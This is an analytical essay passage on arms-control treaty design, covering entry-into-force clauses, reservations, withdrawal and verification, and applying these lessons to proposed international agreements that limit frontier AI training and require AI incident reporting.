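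Jana von Stein called this the difference between screening and constraining in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005). She studied an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries which accepted the rule were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. When von Stein used a statistical model that estimated which countries would accept the rule and allowed for this in estimating their behaviour, most of the apparent effect disappeared.

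Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They matched countries that had accepted the rule with similar ones that hadn't, and still found an effect. Two careful teams reached opposite conclusions about the same promise. Their methods rest on different assumptions about what the data leave out, and no one can tell from the data which assumptions are right.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu studied the same problem for the NPT in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using yearly data on which countries pursued nuclear weapons. To allow for screening, they estimated each country's general willingness to accept treaties from the other treaties it had joined, then compared NPT members with non-members of similar willingness. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that the treaty restrained some governments, as well as attracting those that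 needed no restraint.

The method would miss a government that decided it no longer wanted the bomb, for its own reasons, and joined the treaty as a result. South Africa did something like this. It built six bombs, took them apart as apartheid was ending, and joined in 1991. Its record with other treaties would not have revealed that decision, so choices like this may explain some of the apparent effect of membership.

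George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more sceptical argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). The paper is theoretical, with historical examples but no statistical estimate of its own. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that states mostly keep their agreements because most agreements are shallow, and that deep ones need stronger enforcement because they give states more reason to cheat.

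*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), the largest recent review, supports part of this. Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance generally worked, while those in other fields, including security, mostly didn't. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to make treaties in those other fields more effective. However, many of the studies had the same trouble with screening that von Stein described, so the review's findings can't be more certain than theirs.

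These studies are a reason to discount long lists of signatories. Most governments have no company capable of training a frontier model, so they can promise to restrain such companies without changing anything they do. The studies are much less informative about the United States and China, because an average over some 190 countries mostly describes countries unlike them. The states that held out longest against the NPT are a better comparison for them than the typical member.

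### How far the record carries over to AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from weapons that governments built for themselves. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences recur in these works: AI is mostly software, private companies develop it, it changes very fast, and limits on it are hard to verify. AI also has uses throughout the economy, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

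Private ownership is probably the least serious of these. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry, and governments already license banks, drug makers and nuclear power companies. But companies make domestic approval harder by lobbying ministries and legislators, as the drug companies did over the biological protocol. A sponsor of an AI treaty should therefore expect some of a refusing government's objections to come from the country's AI labs.

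The ease of copying software matters more. Under the missile treaty of 1987, American inspectors could watch a Soviet missile explode and know that it was gone. Nobody can be as sure that a government has deleted its last copy of a model's weights. Copying also makes withdrawal easier. Finland has to buy or build new mines to replace the ones it destroyed, which gives its neighbours some warning. A state leaving an AI agreement might restore a banned model from a saved copy in an afternoon.

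Some of the researchers Hatz reviews respond that governments should control the hardware instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips from a few suppliers, much as building a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. Baker argues that the difficulties could shrink to a level nuclear inspectors have handled before if monitors focus on chips and engineers prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling computing power but accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and nothing in nuclear history resembles releasing trained weights that anyone can then run.

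Civilian use is a harder problem for the comparison, since AI data centres, unlike nuclear warheads, do commercial work. The biological protocol is a closer precedent here than the missile treaty, because it also concerned commercial facilities with trade secrets, where a forbidden activity looks much like a permitted one. The United States rejected that protocol. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, draws a more hopeful lesson from the missile treaty, whose negotiators found a way to tell a banned missile from a nearly identical permitted one. Hickey argues that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before negotiations begin.

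Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Nuclear history provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan's lesson that a rival won't accept terms that lock in someone else's lead. And it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because leaders seriously considered giving up the bomb between 1944 and 1951. Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation found that the two sides needed more trust when the safety technology was more complex, because explaining it could expose sensitive information. American and Chinese officials who want to exchange methods for testing AI models will face the same difficulty, despite the different technology.

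This defence works better for generating ideas than for predicting what a government will sign. Gorbachev accepted inspectors, which is a reason to ask whether a Chinese leader might, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Some of the writers Hatz reviews acknowledge this limit. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear age is a single case whose record may be biased, and Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

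The most damaging difference may be how fast AI changes. France and China took more than two decades to join the NPT, and nuclear weapons remained much the same kind of thing in that time. A limit on AI training based on today's computing power could be obsolete before enough states had ratified it. Hatz sees a similar problem in the research. Early studies compared AI with the uncertain 1940s, later ones compared it with inspection agencies and arms-control treaties, and the most relevant comparison may be changing faster than scholars can publish.

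## Treaty clauses that let a reluctant state sign

Drafters can bring an AI agreement into effect sooner by letting each state decide which others must join before the agreement binds it. They can also let a state keep a right to retaliate, commit for a limited time, or leave in an emergency. These clauses make it easier to sign, but they weaken the agreement.

### How Latin America's nuclear ban gathered members

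The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which governments opened for signature in Mexico City in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its Article 28, which NUS Centre for International Law's *1967 Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* reproduces, set four requirements for the treaty to take effect:

- Every state in the region had to ratify it.
- Outside countries with territory in the region, such as France, had to ratify a protocol covering that territory.
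- All the nuclear powers had to ratify a second protocol promising to respect the ban.
- Members had to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

These terms protected each state from being bound alone, but they also let a single holdout stop the treaty for everyone. The next paragraph therefore gave each state the right to waive the requirements for itself, "wholly or in part". If a state waived them all, the treaty bound it immediately.

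Mexico did this in September 1967 and El Salvador the following April, which put the treaty in force between them. Mexico had to call a meeting to set up the treaty's agency, OPANAL, once the treaty bound eleven states, and Barbados became the eleventh in April 1969. The figures below come from dates in OPANAL's *Memorandum from the General Secretariat* (1995), except the last, which comes from NTI's *Tlatelolco Treaty*.

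| Date | States bound |
|---|---|
| End of 1968 | 6 |
| End of 1970 | 16 |
| End of 1980 | 22 |
| End of 1990 | 23 |
| End of 1994 | 28 |
| October 2002 | 33 (the whole region) |

Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in January 1968 without waiving its conditions for entry into force (United Nations Treaty Series, 1968), so the treaty did not bind Brazil until it issued a waiver in May 1994. Chile ratified in 1974 and also waited until 1994, the year Argentina joined, to issue a waiver. Without the waiver clause, the treaty would have bound no state until October 2002, when Cuba became the last to ratify.

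The early start also let the members amend the text. In August 1992 they moved special inspections from OPANAL to the IAEA and barred anyone who received a member's reports from passing them on without that member's consent. OPANAL credits these amendments with enabling Argentina, Brazil and Chile to join. But Argentina and Brazil had already signed a joint inspection agreement with the IAEA, so the amendments may only have removed a last obstacle. The table also makes the waiver clause look more effective than it was, because most of the early members had no prospect of building a bomb.

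The main drawback was that the treaty bound some neighbours and not others. A government could also take credit for ratifying a treaty that didn't bind it, as Brazil could for 26 years.

### Why the test ban waits for 44 states

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty can't take effect until 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the conference that negotiated the treaty. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026), but nine of the 44 are still not parties. CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) lists them. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia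 signed and ratified, then withdrew its ratification. India, North Korea and Pakistan haven't signed.

The list came out of a dispute over India, Israel and Pakistan, the three countries outside the NPT that could test a bomb. Many delegations wanted a simple number of ratifications, like the 65 that the Chemical Weapons Convention required. According to *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the talks for UNIDIR, Britain, Russia and China insisted that these three countries and the five recognised nuclear powers all ratify first. Britain thought Pakistan would sign if it knew the treaty couldn't bind it before India, and that India would then sign too because it would hate to be alone outside.

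India had already said it wouldn't join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. In June 1996 it withdrew its monitoring stations from the planned verification network. It also proposed that the treaty take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. Pakistan then declined to sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

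Australia had suggested a waiver like Tlatelolco's. Other delegations objected that the test ban needed a shared network of sensors and inspectors, whereas each Tlatelolco member made its own arrangements with the IAEA. To meet this fair objection, the chairman, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed that if some of the named states still hadn't ratified after five years, the treaty would take effect anyway once it had 75 ratifications. Any ratifying state could ask for a conference, which could still bring the treaty into effect by a two-thirds vote, and a state that disliked the result could defer its own membership. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal.

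They probably didn't all need the strict rule. The evidence about Russia is one former American official's memory of a memo in which Russia proposed that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the wider talks failed. China's ambassador called on-site inspections a make-or-break issue, but never said the same of the 44-state rule. In late June, Britain told its ambassador to be more flexible, but it was too late to make a difference. Ramaker may therefore have given the treaty a crippling clause to win over governments that didn't all require it.

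A state that waits under the Tlatelolco design mainly delays the treaty for itself, but each of the nine states holding up the test ban delays it for everyone and can ask for something in return for ratifying. At the 2025 conference on the test ban, Egypt said it was unviable to call for entry into force without also addressing universal membership of the NPT, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Members cannot amend the entry-into-force rule first, because they can propose amendments only after the treaty has entered into force.

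The test ban treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and most nuclear powers have stopped testing. But in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Nobody can use the treaty to send inspectors to investigate until it takes effect.

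The nine holdouts also show that removing the fear of being bound alone, as conditional entry does, won't persuade a government that has a different objection. None of them would be bound alone if it ratified now, because the treaty can't bind anyone until all 44 states have ratified. They must object to something else, such as giving up tests at all, or be withholding ratification to use in bargaining.

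### Reservations, time limits and withdrawal

Many governments attached a reservation to the Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical and biological warfare. Jean Pascal Zanders, a historian of the Protocol, quotes the typical wording, under which a state would "cease to be bound" towards any country whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. The Soviet Union joined with such a reservation in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*. The United States reserved a narrower right, covering only chemical weapons, when it ratified in 1975.

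These reservations addressed states' fear of having the only army without gas. But according to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, they turned the Protocol into a promise not to use such weapons first. Armies therefore had a reason to keep their stockpiles. Ireland dropped its reservations in 1972, giving up the right to retaliate with these weapons. Zanders writes that most parties have now done the same, to avoid contradicting the later conventions that ban the weapons in all circumstances.

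A right to retaliate would be fairly harmless in a pledge to report AI incidents, because a state that stops reporting can soon start again. It would be much more dangerous in a limit on training AI models. A state that wrongly believed its rival had cheated could train a forbidden model in response, and might still have it after discovering the mistake.

A treaty can also limit how long the promise lasts. The NPT had a first term of 25 years, so a government could give up nuclear weapons in 1968 without promising to do without them forever. After 25 years, members had to meet and decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, so a member that no longer wanted the treaty couldn't end it just by blocking agreement on an extension. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

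Bargaining theory suggests that an agreement with an end date is easier to reach but harder to enforce. If monitors need six months to detect cheating, the threat of ending it can't deter a state from cheating in the agreement's last six months. Renewal may also fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes in a survey of exit clauses that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired after using up its ten-year term and one five-year extension.

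Most arms-control treaties also let a state leave in an emergency. Under the test ban, a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized its supreme interests". It must give six months' notice and explain why, but it judges for itself whether the events qualify. The United States also wanted a right to opt out after ten years but dropped that demand during the talks, according to the Acronym Institute.

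Governments have used withdrawal clauses sparingly. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT in 1993, reversed itself before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, though many other members don't recognise its withdrawal.

A notice period gives the other members little warning if the departing state has kept a copy of a banned model, so an AI agreement would need inspections to continue until the last day of the period.

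### Two drafts of an agreement on advanced AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

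The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit that some models already public in 2025 had exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

The draft offers the United States and China a great deal of control. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. Neither would have to rely on a UN agency to judge whether the other was complying. Smaller countries would get access to permitted AI infrastructure and some security benefits, and might face sanctions if they stayed out.

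To verify compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips through company records, power use, whistleblowers and spying. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could examine training code and data but not take data away. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach the banned level of training compute, but only 15 days to reach the level that requires approval. The chip rules are therefore much better at preventing large banned training runs than small unapproved ones.

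Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of the objections to their agreement, including that it would mean giving up useful AI, sacrifice the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They reply that a race to superintelligence would be less safe and would concentrate power even more. A government that doesn't share their view of the danger has little reason to agree, and they concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They therefore suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

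The restrictions on research are harder to defend. By their estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, so a limit on computing alone would soon be too loose. They would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden work, which seems far less reliable than counting chips. Beijing might also notice that existing models would stay in use. If the American ones were better, the halt could preserve America's advantage, much as Moscow thought the Baruch Plan would.

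Finke starts from a similar limit on computing and asks how governments would get out of it. The recommended agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for safely relaxing the limit. These conditions cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the members can't agree on them, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could also leave on four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A member that saw an outsider start building could be free to respond by the time the outsider finished.

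This would suit a government that fears a permanent commitment more than a temporary one. It would do little to reassure a government that fears cheating, because Finke leaves checking the limit to other proposals and assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips. Without that power, members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke also sees problems with each way of ending the limit. A fixed date may arrive while the danger remains, and AI companies that expect the limit to lapse will prepare to race. A rule that relaxes the limit after a period without AI incidents would give opponents of relaxation a reason to cause an incident. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one condition for lifting the halt they propose, but Finke doubts that governments would accept the loss of sovereignty.

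The default in Finke's own proposal may be a bigger weakness. The limit ends if the members agree on nothing, so a government that wants to race only has to reject every proposed condition for five years. The NPT's drafters avoided this problem by letting a majority choose among different extensions.

### A conditional pledge to report AI incidents

Suppose that Arvia, Belmar and a third country, Corrin, are negotiating a treaty on AI incidents. Unlike the alert channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, it has a threshold and conditions. The draft says roughly this:

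1. A state must report within 72 hours any AI failure that kills people or shuts down a hospital or power grid in another country. It need not name the model.
2. On ratifying, a state may name rivals. Its duty begins on the first day when theirs can begin too, and ends if theirs does.
3. No duty begins until the method of checking has passed a test.
4. A state may waive either condition for itself at any time.
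5. The members run a small office to receive the reports, and can add duties only by consensus. Any member may send copies to the UN.

The second clause has to make the duties of Arvia and its rivals begin on the same day. If it required only that the rivals had ratified, the treaty could bind Arvia while a rival was still waiting for another state, as Brazil did. If it required the rivals to be bound already, two states that named each other would wait forever.

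The checkers compare reports with news coverage and with hospital and power-grid records that members agree to share. To test the method, a team from a neutral country adds 20 invented incidents to those records, and the method passes if the checkers find at least 12. A method that finds three quarters of incidents would pass about 96% of the time, while one that finds only a third would pass about 1% of the time. The test can't show how well the method would detect incidents that a government was working hard to hide.

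Arvia, which fears being bound alone, can ratify at once and name both rivals. If it still refuses, that fear wasn't the main obstacle.

Belmar distrusts inspection, so it will like that nobody enters its laboratories and that reports needn't name its models. It will worry about what else the shared records reveal, so it may want to see the test results before ratifying. Someone else must hide the invented incidents, because Belmar could hide them so well that the method would never pass the test.

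Corrin rejects UN bodies, so it will turn to the fifth clause. It should accept an office that belongs to the members, as long as the office can't give itself new powers. But Corrin may really object to any new multilateral duty, in which case moving the office out of the UN won't help. By the earlier rough estimates, that objection is the most likely explanation of the American refusals.

The table shows which states would be bound if Belmar held out for a while, under this treaty and under one that all three must ratify.

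| Event | Bound under this draft | Bound if all three must ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Arvia ratifies, naming Belmar and Corrin | None | None |
| Corrin ratifies, naming Arvia | None | None |
| The checking method passes its test | None | None |
| Arvia stops waiting for Belmar | Arvia and Corrin | None |
| Belmar ratifies, naming both | All three | All three |

Until Belmar joins, Arvia and Corrin get no reports from it, and Belmar's incidents may be the ones they most need to hear about. They can still choose to start without Belmar, whereas the members of the test ban can't go ahead without India.
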